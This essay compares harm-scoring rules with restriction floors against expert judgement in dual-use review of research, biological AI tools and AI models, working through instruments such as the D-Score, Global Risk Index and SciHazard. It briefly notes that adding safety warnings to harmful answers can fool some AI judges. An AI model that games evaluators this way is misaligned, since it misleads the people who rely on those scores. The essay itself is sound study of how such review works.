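# Harm Scores with Mandatory Restriction Floors versus Expert Judgement in Dual-Use Review

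## What dual-use review decides, and two ways of deciding

In dual-use review, a funder, journal, company or government decides whether, and on what terms, to fund, publish, release or sell something that can be used both for beneficial purposes and to cause serious harm deliberately. The item may be a research project, a dataset, software, hardware or an AI model. Walsh notes in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) that steps to reduce the risks of a dual-use technology would probably hold back its benefits too.

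Almost any finding in biology could help somebody do damage, so reviewers need a narrower category. US policy long used "dual use research of concern", or DURC. The National Institutes of Health's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a guide for universities and their review committees, defines DURC by three conditions. Experts must be able to foresee the harm based on current understanding, the results must be open to direct misuse, and the threat must be significant, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

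### Four cases and five outcomes

Suppose a virologist asks a US agency for money to study how a virus spreads. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency must refuse if the work has a substantial risk of making the virus more transmissible and could seriously harm society. If that result is only a possibility, the agency may fund the work once an independent board has reviewed the plan and recommended it.

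In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere showing that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that slipped past the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The team had consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, and according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* their advice conflicted. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague to reproduce, The Tech (2025) reported. Under the arrangement eventually reached, a nonprofit manages the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose to an expert committee and sign a usage agreement.

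AI companies make similar decisions about their own products. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing*. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, and kept a less restricted one, Mythos 5, for selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that safeguards block the public version's answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and, in most cases, pass the question to a weaker model.

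Export licensing involves the state directly. The fifteen pathogens and toxins covered by the 2014 DURC rules are all on the US Commerce Department's control list, so a laboratory may need a licence to send one abroad. It may also need a licence to share information about producing or manipulating these agents, even inside the United States, where the law treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export". According to the National Institutes of Health, a DURC label does not by itself bring research under export control.

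Reviewers in all these settings choose among much the same outcomes, which run from the least restrictive to the most.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The item goes ahead without special terms | Most grants and papers |
| Clear with conditions | The item goes ahead with safeguards attached | Fable 5, with some answers blocked |
| Limit access | Only vetted people or organisations get the item | Mythos 5; the tiered protein data |
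| Withhold | The owner keeps the item back, wholly or in part | The protein-screening flaw, until companies had a fix |
| Prohibit | The reviewing body forbids the work, its funding or the transfer | US federal money for the most dangerous pathogen experiments |

An item can move along this scale. The protein researchers kept their discovery confidential while they and the synthesis companies repaired the screening software, and only then moved to publication with limited access. Most items never leave the top row. Between 2005 and 2008 the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 submissions in biology, identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason, according to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

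### Scores with a restriction floor

One way to decide is to rate the possible harm separately on several harm dimensions, such as severity, ease of misuse and lack of defences. A written description, called an anchor, defines each score. A rule then turns the scores into a decision. The simplest rule combines them into one composite score, such as their sum, average or product, and applies a consequence when that score reaches a cutoff.

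Such a rule is compensatory, meaning that a low score on one dimension can offset a high score on another. School exams work this way when only the average counts, because a pupil can make up for a bad mark in mathematics with a good one in history. Some schools also require a pass in mathematics, whatever the average. That requirement is non-compensatory, and so is a restriction floor. Once a designated dimension reaches its cutoff, the floor sets a minimum level of restriction that applies whatever the other scores are.

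Suppose raters score a manuscript from 1 to 5 and give it 5 for severity, 1 for ease of misuse and 2 for lack of defences. The average is 2.67. If the journal limits access only at an average of 3 or more, it publishes the paper in full despite the maximum severity score. Multiplying the scores gives 10 out of a possible 125, which is proportionally even lower. If the journal adds a floor that requires at least limited access for a severity score of 5, it limits access whatever the average.

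The five outcomes run from 0 (clear) to 4 (prohibit). *C* is the level given by the composite score, and *F* is the floor's level, which is 0 when the designated dimension stays below its cutoff. The rule returns the larger of the two, max(*C*, *F*). In the example, *C* is 0 and *F* is 2, so the result is 2.

A floor is the least restriction reviewers may impose, though they may impose more. An override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the rule's result, can therefore move the manuscript from limited access to withholding but not to open publication. An institution that adopts a floor accepts some needless restriction to protect against lenient decisions in the cases it fears most.

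A scoring rule need not contain a floor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for the cyber risks of AI models that estimates how much harm a model would add through each route of attack and how far each way of releasing it would reduce exposure. In the paper's calculation for June 2026, internal use was the only release condition that clearly brought the most advanced models within the acceptable range of harm. Access for trusted customers might also suffice if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough. This reasoning is compensatory because good safeguards can offset a dangerous capability. The calculation put public access above the acceptable range even with ordinary strong safeguards, yet Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public that same month. This is weak evidence against the release, because the paper bases its argument on the structure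 of the method and describes its present inputs as scenario assumptions that still need historical calibration.

### Specialists who weigh the whole case

The alternative is expert judgement, in which specialists consider all the facts of a case together without a fixed formula. They can give weight to a benefit that no score sheet lists, or decide that a frightening result adds little to what an attacker could already learn.

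In a paper from early 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents described inserting a gene for an immune-system protein into the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones, and critics feared that the same technique might make smallpox deadlier. Scientific officials in Australia and the editors of the *Journal of Virology* weighed that danger against the paper's value for fighting disease and decided in favour of publication. A restriction floor for work that defeats vaccines would have ruled out full publication before anyone discussed the benefits. Supporters of the two methods disagree about whether that would have been better.

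Structured judgement falls between these methods. Set questions or ratings guide the experts, who still make the final decision. The 2014 guide from the National Institutes of Health, for example, sets out six steps for a university committee. Members check whether the project uses one of the fifteen listed agents, and whether it could produce one of seven listed effects. They then assess the risk of misuse and decide whether the project is DURC. If it is, they assess its benefits, weigh these against the risks and draft a plan to reduce the danger. According to the guide, most DURC is expected to go ahead with suitable precautions.

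Both methods need experts, because somebody has to supply the harm scores. Walsh divides a biological attack into six steps, from the first intention to the release of a pathogen, and considers how AI might raise the chance of success at each. The data to put numbers on those chances do not exist, so experts must decide what "low", "medium" and "high" mean. Walsh's table of ratings includes a note that they are one author's judgements. A restriction floor leaves that uncertainty in place and only stops experts from letting other considerations outweigh a high rating once they have given it.

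### The Fink report and its seven experiments

Modern lists of worrying research go back largely to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a US report of 2004 known as the Fink report after Gerald Fink, who chaired its committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, calls it the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of September 2001. The committee found that no body in any country had the authority to review a proposed experiment for its potential for misuse before it began. It named seven kinds of experiment that should undergo such a review, namely those that would:

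1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help an agent evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee meant this list as a trigger for discussion. Researchers would state on a form whether their project fell under any of the seven headings. One of the roughly 400 local biosafety committees in the United States would then weigh the project's benefits against its dangers and, in most cases, either let it go ahead or refer it to a higher level. Referred projects would go to a national advisory committee, and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health for approval or denial. The National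 Academies argued against banning whole categories because even the experiments most open to misuse might help defend against disease. They held that weighing benefits against dangers depended on "expert scientific judgment", but acknowledged that expertise in one field might not be enough to see what a result meant in another.

Lists, questionnaires and scores followed. Three British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, adopted review procedures for risky grant applications in 2005, as Rappert recounts. The US rules of 2014 covered seven experimental effects in work with fifteen named agents. In 2018 the National Academies published a framework for rating how much concern different uses of synthetic biology deserve. The US policy of July 2026 then based a funding ban on a list much like Fink's, so fitting a category that was once meant to prompt discussion can now be enough to rule out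 funding.

### What a comparison has to measure

Supporters of floors and of expert discretion tend to think of different strengths. A fair comparison covers accuracy, consistency, speed, accountability, resistance to pressure and the handling of new cases.

Dual-use review can err by restricting something safe, a false alarm, or by clearing something dangerous, a miss. People notice false alarms because the researchers who lose money or publications complain. After the 2026 policy appeared, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Misses can stay hidden for years. Rappert cites a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM's journals, of which only three underwent extra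 biosecurity review. The number could be that low because dangerous papers were rare or because reviewers failed to recognise them.

Consistency is easier to measure, because two raters can score the same item and compare results. Researchers often express their agreement as kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a kappa of 0.79 for a scoring guide applied to eight papers. The guide grades how well researchers document their safety claims, which is simpler than predicting what a malicious reader could do with them. High agreement would not prove the scores right, since raters can make the same mistake.

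A rule that needs only a few ratings should be faster than a committee. The 2026 US policy gives its independent board 90 days for an ordinary case, roughly as long as Anthropic took to go from a restricted preview to a public model.

Accountability means that an outsider can trace a decision to the reasons for it and the people responsible. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, makes accountability part of its case for the new policy. On a web page introducing the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it promises one clear standard in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies". Expert panels can also give reasons for their decisions, but Rappert found little public information on what such reviews had concluded.

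Applicants who want money, editors who want an important paper and companies that want revenue put pressure on reviewers to approve. A floor fixed in advance gives them less to bargain over, though they can still press the rater to give a 4 instead of a 5. Reviewers may also favour approval without being lobbied. The National Institutes of Health warn that committee members may have more practice judging the benefits of research than its risks.

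Fixed lists look weakest in new cases. The 2014 US rules excluded experiments done purely on computers, so they would not have required a review of the discovery that AI could disguise dangerous proteins. The scientists involved recognised the hazard themselves and kept it confidential until the screening companies had a fix.

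## How harm is turned into numbers

To build a harm score, designers choose the dimensions, write an anchor for each rating, pick the raters, set a rule for combining the ratings and attach consequences to the results. Each of these choices can change what reviewers restrict.

Failure-First, a small AI safety project, proposed the D-Score to help researchers decide how much to reveal about a weakness they have found in AI systems. The Global Risk Index covers biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in 2025 with RAND Europe, an arm of the US research organisation RAND. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) sets out the method. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scores the harmfulness of AI models' answers to dangerous scientific questions.

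The other two instruments concern research in progress. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) contains a probability-by-impact matrix that RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, designed for its own projects. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a web questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office for people who work with microorganisms.

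| Instrument | Ratings | Combining rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Score, from Failure-First | Specificity, reproducibility, target scope and lack of defences, each 0–3 | Sum, from 0 to 12 | 0–3: disclose in full; 4–6: keep back operational details; 7–9: tell vendors and regulators first; 10–12: withhold |
| Global Risk Index, from Zakaria | Misuse-relevant capabilities; maturity and availability | One composite score | Red: action recommended; Amber: consider action; all others: no immediate action |
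| SciHazard score, from Li and colleagues | Severity of the request, 1–5; refusal, 0 or 1; executability and net-new risk, each 1–4 | Severity × refusal × (executability + net-new risk) ÷ 8 | None; the score compares AI models |
| Matrix in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* | Four questions on likelihood and four on consequences, each 1–5 | Average each group, then look up the pair in a five-by-five table | Four levels, from no restriction to a halt |
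| Quickscan, from Vennis and colleagues | Fifteen questions, answered yes, no or unknown | None | Any "yes" or "unknown": discuss the project with an adviser |

### Choosing the dimensions

In the D-Score, specificity is the amount of operational detail in a finding, and reproducibility is how easily a non-expert could repeat the attack from what the researchers disclose. Target scope is the number of deployed systems at risk. Defence availability is scored in reverse, so a high rating means that nobody knows a good defence.

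None of these dimensions measures how severe the consequences would be. A published trick that let anyone make any chatbot swear, with no defence in sight, would score the maximum of 12. A trick that made one hospital's system recommend fatal doses could score no more than 10, because it threatens fewer systems. An earlier, purely qualitative framework from Failure-First did include severity.

RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, from February 2026, presents a tool that covers five viral functions somebody might use AI to modify. It separately rates the severity of the change and the capability a person would need to make it. Separate ratings let a reviewer distinguish a modest change within a student's reach from a catastrophic one that only a few laboratories could attempt, whereas a single rating for "danger" might put both in the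 middle of the scale.

Designers also decide which items to rate. The Global Risk Index defined eight categories of tool and found 1,131 tools, according to Zakaria. A literature search produced 890, expert suggestions 196 and targeted searches 45. The index shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of capability and picked 57 for full assessment, aiming for a spread of tasks, designs and kinds of possible misuse.

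None of the five instruments assigns a number to benefits. The Meselson Center's form collects them in words, and the centre's leaders weigh them against the risk afterwards. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. A high score therefore means that an item looks dangerous, but it does not show that the world would be better off without it.

Dimensions can also overlap. The Quickscan has separate questions about virulence, transmissibility, drug resistance and "harmful effects", and about consequences for ecology, the economy and society. A single change that makes a crop disease more virulent could easily produce four or five "yes" answers. Vennis and colleagues write that more "yes" answers make it more likely that research has dual-use characteristics, but some of those answers may reflect the same danger, which would then be counted more than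 once.

### Writing the anchors

Good anchors describe something a rater can check. For reproducibility, a D-Score of 0 means nobody could repeat the attack from the disclosure alone. A 1 means a specialist could do it with moderate effort, a 2 means a software engineer could do it with public tools, and a 3 means anyone with access to the model could do it. Two raters might still disagree about what a software engineer can do, but they would be answering the same question.

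Defence availability is harder to score. A 2 means that no tested defence exists but researchers could plausibly build one, so the score depends on the rater's knowledge of current research and guess about its future. Failure-First identifies this dimension and reproducibility as the ones raters are most likely to disagree on.

Li and colleagues tie part of their severity scale to law. They drew 1,548 controlled substances from sources such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the European Union's chemicals rules, then generated questions about how someone might obtain, improve, store or spread each one. Raters place each question on one of five levels based on its standing on official control lists, the scale and permanence of the possible harm, and the intent behind the request.

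Intent matters because the same substance can appear in a request for a weapon and in a request for an antidote. Li and colleagues wrote 600 further questions to test whether AI models can tell such requests apart. These questions reuse the alarming vocabulary but concern defence, detection or emergency response, so a good rule should let them through. Official lists give raters a firmer basis than their own impressions, but a list of named substances won't include a molecule that nobody has made yet. For fields without physical materials, such as computer science and law, Li and colleagues built the questions from harmful scenarios instead.

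The Meselson Center took its likelihood anchors from a US intelligence directive that assigns a range of probabilities to phrases such as "very unlikely". The centre reduced the directive's seven ranges to a five-point scale by merging the lowest two and the highest two, which made the scale coarser at both ends.

Even a carefully anchored rating goes out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sorts biological AI capabilities into risk tiers, treats a capability's tier as dependent on context rather than fixed. Failure-First recommends rescoring a finding when a defence appears, when another group publishes the same result or when more systems become vulnerable. It also recommends that any finding scoring 7 or more be reviewed after twelve months. For similar reasons, Vennis and colleagues want researchers to repeat the Quickscan during a project.

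### Choosing the raters

Researchers usually understand their own work best, but they also have reasons to want it published. Failure-First warns that researchers tend to underrate the risk of their own findings, and asks for a second rating from an independent ethics reviewer. If the two ratings differ by more than two points on a dimension, the researcher and reviewer discuss the difference and use the higher rating by default. Each dimension is scored from 0 to 3, so this happens only when one of them gives a 0 and the other a 3. A 1 from the researcher and a 3 from the reviewer would not trigger a discussion, although that difference could move a finding into the next action band.

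Researchers start the Quickscan alone. At the Meselson Center, project leaders complete a short form before approval and a longer one early in the project. The centre expects the first to take about half an hour and the second about an hour. Project leaders may answer "I don't know" to questions about detecting or containing misuse, which may lie outside their expertise. Managers check the answers and can call in a panel that includes outside specialists, but the centre makes the final decision.

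Li and colleagues had three AI models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the severity of each question independently. The majority rating was used, and human experts settled ties and cases where a model refused to answer. One attraction of this arrangement is that it saves human time. When Li and colleagues had people rate AI models' answers, each answer took an average of 1.47 hours, plus 0.62 hours per round of review. At that pace, rating one answer to each of the 2,400 hazardous questions would take about 3,500 hours before any review.

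RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a similar division of labour for a planned successor to the Global Risk Index. A specialised language model will read technical descriptions of new tools and screen them first, and experts will then review those that look most important. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, but states that the result will not serve as a safety certificate. That caution is sensible, since a developer who wants a low rating could learn which answers produce one.

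### Combining the ratings

The D-Score is an unweighted sum of its dimension scores. Failure-First rejected weights because choosing them requires a theory of which dimension matters most, and because they can hide the designer's preferences. Equal weighting also relies on a theory, that one point is worth the same on every dimension.

Four ratings from 0 to 3 can be combined in 256 ways, 44 of which add up to 6. Failure-First discusses two of these. One is a purely theoretical finding that gives an attacker nothing to use, rated 0 for specificity and reproducibility but 3 for target scope and lack of defences. The other is a finding rated 2, 2, 1 and 1, which would give an attacker moderate help. A score of 6 calls for withholding operational details in both cases. Failure-First nevertheless published the theoretical finding openly, which amounts to overriding the score to be more lenient.

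Adding the ratings also means that a single 0 rules out withholding, because withholding requires at least 10 points and a finding with a 0 on any dimension can reach only 9. A finding with a 3 on one dimension and 0 on the rest is released in full, and the D-Score has no restriction floor to prevent this.

Li and colleagues multiply. Their formula is

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) ÷ 8.

*H* rates the severity of the request from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the AI model refuses and 1 if it answers. *E*, for executability, measures how complete and workable the answer is, and *N*, for net-new risk, measures how much it adds to what the public can already find. *E* and *N* both range from 1 to 4, so the last part of the formula ranges from 1/4 to 1.

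A refusal scores 0 at any level of severity. An answer to a level-5 request scores from 1.25 if it is useless to 5 if it is fully workable and novel. The best possible answer to a level-1 request scores only 1, which is less than a useless answer to a level-5 request. The formula is still compensatory, because a vague answer lowers the score of a high-severity request, but severity sets a minimum score for any answer.

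To assess executability, an AI model draws up a ten-item checklist for each question and marks some items as "blockers", steps without which the procedure cannot work. If an answer fails even one blocker, a preliminary rule caps its executability at a low level, however good the rest is. The cap is non-compensatory, like a restriction floor, but it works in the opposite direction by limiting how dangerous an answer can look. Another AI model then gives the final rating and may depart from the cap.

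The Global Risk Index's composite score reflects a tool's maturity and availability as well as its capability, so two tools with equally dangerous capabilities can fall into different bands if one is a finished public program and the other an unreleased prototype. Availability can change faster than capability, and it mostly increases. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool after an open-source release, and reports that over 60% of the tools in the highest band are open source.

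The Meselson Center averages the four likelihood ratings and the four consequence ratings separately, then finds the matrix cell where the two averages meet. Both averages are compensatory, meaning that several mild ratings can offset an alarming one. Such matrices are common. *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), applies one to a hostile state's misuse of toxin-loaded nanocarriers, which are tiny particles designed to deliver drugs. CDC's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026), a spreadsheet for clinical and public health laboratories, combines scores, weights and a standard matrix.

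### Attaching actions

The score matters only because it determines how a finding is restricted. Lowering the D-Score's cutoff for withholding from 10 to 9 would raise the number of rating combinations in the top band from 15 to 35. Real findings will not be spread evenly across the combinations, but a one-point change could clearly affect how many are withheld. Failure-First chose its cutoffs by judgement and has no evidence that disclosing findings rated 7 to 9 does more harm than disclosing findings rated 4 to 6.

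The Global Risk Index put 13 of its 57 tools in the Red band and 15 in Amber, leaving 29 that need no immediate action. The Red tools include several that could help someone predict which mutations might let a pandemic virus escape immunity. The designers chose the 57 for variety from a list of advanced tools, so the 23% rated Red does not estimate what share of biological AI tools are dangerous. A Red rating does not restrict a tool. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of priority tools, and Amber tools need case-by-case follow-up.

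The worked example in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* is a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2. It falls into the intermediate group, where the recommendation is to go ahead but publish without the methods or sensitive data. Managers treat the group as their main consideration but may still decide otherwise.

The Quickscan has the lowest trigger, since one "yes" or "unknown" warrants a conversation with an adviser. Vennis and colleagues say that even fifteen "no" answers do not rule out dual-use potential. Such a sensitive trigger is acceptable because a false alarm leads to a conversation rather than a blocked publication. All of the instruments leave the decision to people, so they are aids to structured judgement. If an institution turned one of these cutoffs into a binding restriction, errors in the underlying numbers would have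 much more serious consequences.

### Arithmetic with ranks

Most harm ratings are ordinal, which means they rank harms without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal. A runner who came first and fifth has the same total as one who came third twice, but the totals do not show which runner had the shorter combined time.

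Suppose project A has a severity of 5 and an ease of misuse of 1, while project B has 3 for both. Adding gives each project 6, but multiplying gives A 5 and B 9, so B looks worse. Relabelling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 changes neither their order nor the raters' judgements. Adding then gives A 17 and B 8, so A looks much worse, while multiplying gives both projects 16.

Adding scores makes sense under one condition, that every step on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten. The sum then ranks items by the product of those quantities, just as adding exponents multiplies numbers. Designers could write anchors that meet this condition, for instance severity levels of ten, a hundred and a thousand deaths. The D-Score's anchors do not meet it, because moving from "an expert could do this" to "a software engineer could do this" might enlarge the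 pool of possible attackers tenfold or a thousandfold.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of tables that turn ratings for frequency and severity into priorities. As Talbot (2018) summarises the argument, such tables can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards and can give identical ratings to very different risks. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

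A table with four cells can give a higher rating to the hazard with the lower expected harm. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. The table rates a hazard "low" if both values are low and "medium" if exactly one is high. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and is rated "low", while one with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected harm of 0.065 and is rated "medium".

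In both of these hazards, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, every one that the table rates "medium" has a smaller expected harm than every one it rates "low", so using the table to choose the worse of two differently rated hazards would be less accurate than tossing a coin. This problem arises when more severe hazards are less likely. Dual-use hazards may well follow this pattern, because the most destructive attacks often require the most skill.

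The Meselson Center cites Cox and acknowledges the problem in its own matrix, which puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same likelihood level. For an attack that would kill a million people, the first implies an average of 100 deaths and the second 10,000. The centre therefore advises taking special care with unlikely but catastrophic cases, including by calculating the expected harm directly where possible.

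A reviewer who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight might reasonably prefer the four-cell table's ranking to one based on expected harm. A restriction floor on severity rests on a similar preference. But the designers should choose that extra weight openly, since a table can also introduce it by accident.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with real quantities and probability distributions that show how uncertain each estimate is. Walsh found that the data for this are often missing in dual-use review, so a distribution might only restate an expert's guess in a more exact form. It would at least show how uncertain the guess is, which a score of 3 does not. Talbot defends matrices as a way to keep a discussion on track and present complicated information quickly. Cox, whom Talbot quotes, advises using them "with caution, and only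 with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and did not call for abolishing them.

### Agreement between raters

A score is of little use if it depends on who fills in the form. One way to test for this is to measure how often two raters agree, but that figure can mislead when almost everything is safe. Suppose two editors each flag 5 of the same 100 manuscripts, and only 2 manuscripts are flagged by both. They agree on 94 manuscripts, the 2 that both flagged and the 92 that neither did, but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them flagged.

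Kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). Two editors who each flagged 5% of manuscripts at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. On scales with several levels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of four levels counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

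Li and colleagues report that their committee of three AI models gave the same severity level as human experts in 91.38% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.96. Together, these figures suggest that most of the mismatches were small. The legal lists probably contributed to this very high agreement, because a rater who can look up a substance has less to decide.

Rating the answers was harder. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rated AI models' answers to 173 high-risk questions. Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 when the same raters gave each answer a single rating for overall harmfulness. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to people giving different, unstated weights to a workable recipe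 for minor harm and a vague idea for a catastrophe.

This is good evidence for rating dimensions separately, although it comes from three people judging chatbot answers, not a panel judging research. Human reviewers of DURC disagree considerably about real cases. The evidence for the formula is weaker. Alpha rose to 0.83 for the composite score, but the annotators did not rate severity themselves. The formula multiplied each person's ratings by a severity level the AI committee had already set, which probably made the results look more alike.

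The fully automatic version's scores agreed with the experts' composite with a weighted kappa of 0.77, against 0.41 for the strongest rival method using the same AI model. However, the composite came from Li and colleagues' own formula, which gave their method an advantage over rivals that define harm differently.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They altered critical values, such as temperatures and concentrations, in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work. Their score fell by about 27%, as it should, while scores from AI judges that gave one overall rating barely changed. They also added safety warnings to harmful answers without changing the content, and scores from one rival method, StrongReject, fell by more than half. Authors who know this can lower a paper's score by adding a warning and leaving the harmful content in place, so designers should run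 tests like these before attaching consequences to a score.

There is less evidence on the other instruments. Failure-First states that nobody has measured inter-rater agreement for the D-Score, which it had applied to only five of its own findings. Vennis and colleagues had experts check the Quickscan's wording and coverage, but report no test of whether two researchers would answer alike. The Meselson Center tried its questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, which can show whether people can use the form. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) notes that the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names avoids advertising dangerous software but prevents outsiders from rating the same tools and comparing results.

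### Testing a score against events

Even perfect agreement would not show that a score predicts harm. Showing that requires comparing scores with later outcomes. Cox observed in 2008 that little rigorous research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* states explicitly that its tiers are a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. Failure-First makes a similar admission about the D-Score.

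A test can overstate how well a score predicts harm if the score already includes knowledge of the outcomes. SpillOver, a tool from a neighbouring field, ranks wildlife viruses by the risk that they will jump to humans and spread. Eight of its 31 risk factors depend on knowing that a virus has already infected people or spread among them. *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* reports that removing those eight factors lowered the ranking's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve from 0.94. This measure of accuracy is 1 when a ranking separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Part of SpillOver's apparent ability to predict therefore came from information about past infections. A misuse score would have the same flaw if raters gave an agent a high score because terrorists had used it, and designers then counted those attacks as successful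 predictions.

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to show soon whether the ratings track harm. Restriction would also distort the record, because a dangerous paper that nobody could read would cause no harm. Researchers can still test parts of the link between ratings and harm. Zakaria recommends red-teaming the tools of greatest concern, in which specialists attempt misuse under controlled conditions. If Red tools gave those specialists no more help than Amber ones, the designers would have reason to revise the ratings.

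## What a restriction floor adds, and where to set it

A review rule can contain several restriction floors, each tied to its own harm dimension. With *C* still standing for the composite score's level and *F*₁ to *F*ₙ for the levels of the floors, the formula becomes

final restriction = max(*C*, *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ).

Each new floor can raise the final restriction but never lower it, so it can prevent misses but also create false alarms.

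### A worked example

Suppose a journal rates each manuscript from 0 to 4 on severity, ease of misuse, accessibility (how easily an attacker could get the materials) and lack of defences. It restricts access to the manuscript if the ratings total 8 or more.

Manuscript A scores 4 for severity and 1, 1 and 0 on the other three ratings. It describes a catastrophic use that few people could carry out and that existing defences would probably stop. Its ratings add up to 6, so the journal publishes it in full. Manuscript B scores 2 on all four, for a total of 8, so the journal limits access to it. If the editors think this is the wrong way round, they can add a floor that limits access to any manuscript with a severity of 4. The journal would then limit access to both manuscripts.

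The editors could also lower the cutoff to 6. That would restrict A, but it would also restrict a manuscript scoring 2, 2, 1 and 1, and it would still clear one scoring 4, 1, 0 and 0. To restrict every manuscript with a severity of 4, as the floor does, they would have to lower the cutoff to 4. The journal would then restrict a milder manuscript scoring 3, 1, 1 and 0, which the floor does not. Doubling the weight of severity would also restrict the milder manuscript, because it would then score exactly 8.

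Four ratings from 0 to 4 can form 625 combinations, and the original rule restricts 355 of them. The table shows how many more each change would restrict.

| Change to the rule | Extra combinations restricted | With severity 4 | With lower severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a floor at severity 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Lower the cutoff to 6 | 148 | 16 | 132 |
| Lower the cutoff to 4 | 235 | 20 | 215 |
| Double the weight of severity | 103 | 20 | 83 |

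These counts are not forecasts of a journal's workload, but they do show how precisely a floor can target one kind of case.

No choice of weights can reproduce the floor exactly. With the floor in place, the journal restricts both a manuscript scoring 4, 0, 0, 0 and one scoring 0, 4, 4, 0. A third manuscript scoring 2, 2, 2, 0 lies halfway between them on every dimension, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs. Any weighted-sum rule that restricts the first two must therefore restrict the third. The journal clears the third manuscript, because its severity is only 2 and its ratings add up to 6.

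The drawback of this precision is that the outcome depends on a single rating. If the rater scores A's severity as 3, the floor has no effect and the journal publishes the paper in full.

### Dimensions that suffice and dimensions that contribute

A floor suits a dimension that can justify restriction by itself. Designers can test for this by setting all the other dimensions to their lowest ratings and asking whether they would still want to restrict the item. For the journal's severity floor, the test case is an item rated 4 for severity and 0 on the other three dimensions. Limiting access to it achieves nothing if a 0 for ease of misuse means that nobody could ever carry out the attack, but the floor makes more sense if a 0 only means that the attack looks very hard today. So whether severity alone justifies restriction depends partly on how the ratings for the other dimensions are defined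 and how far the designers trust them.

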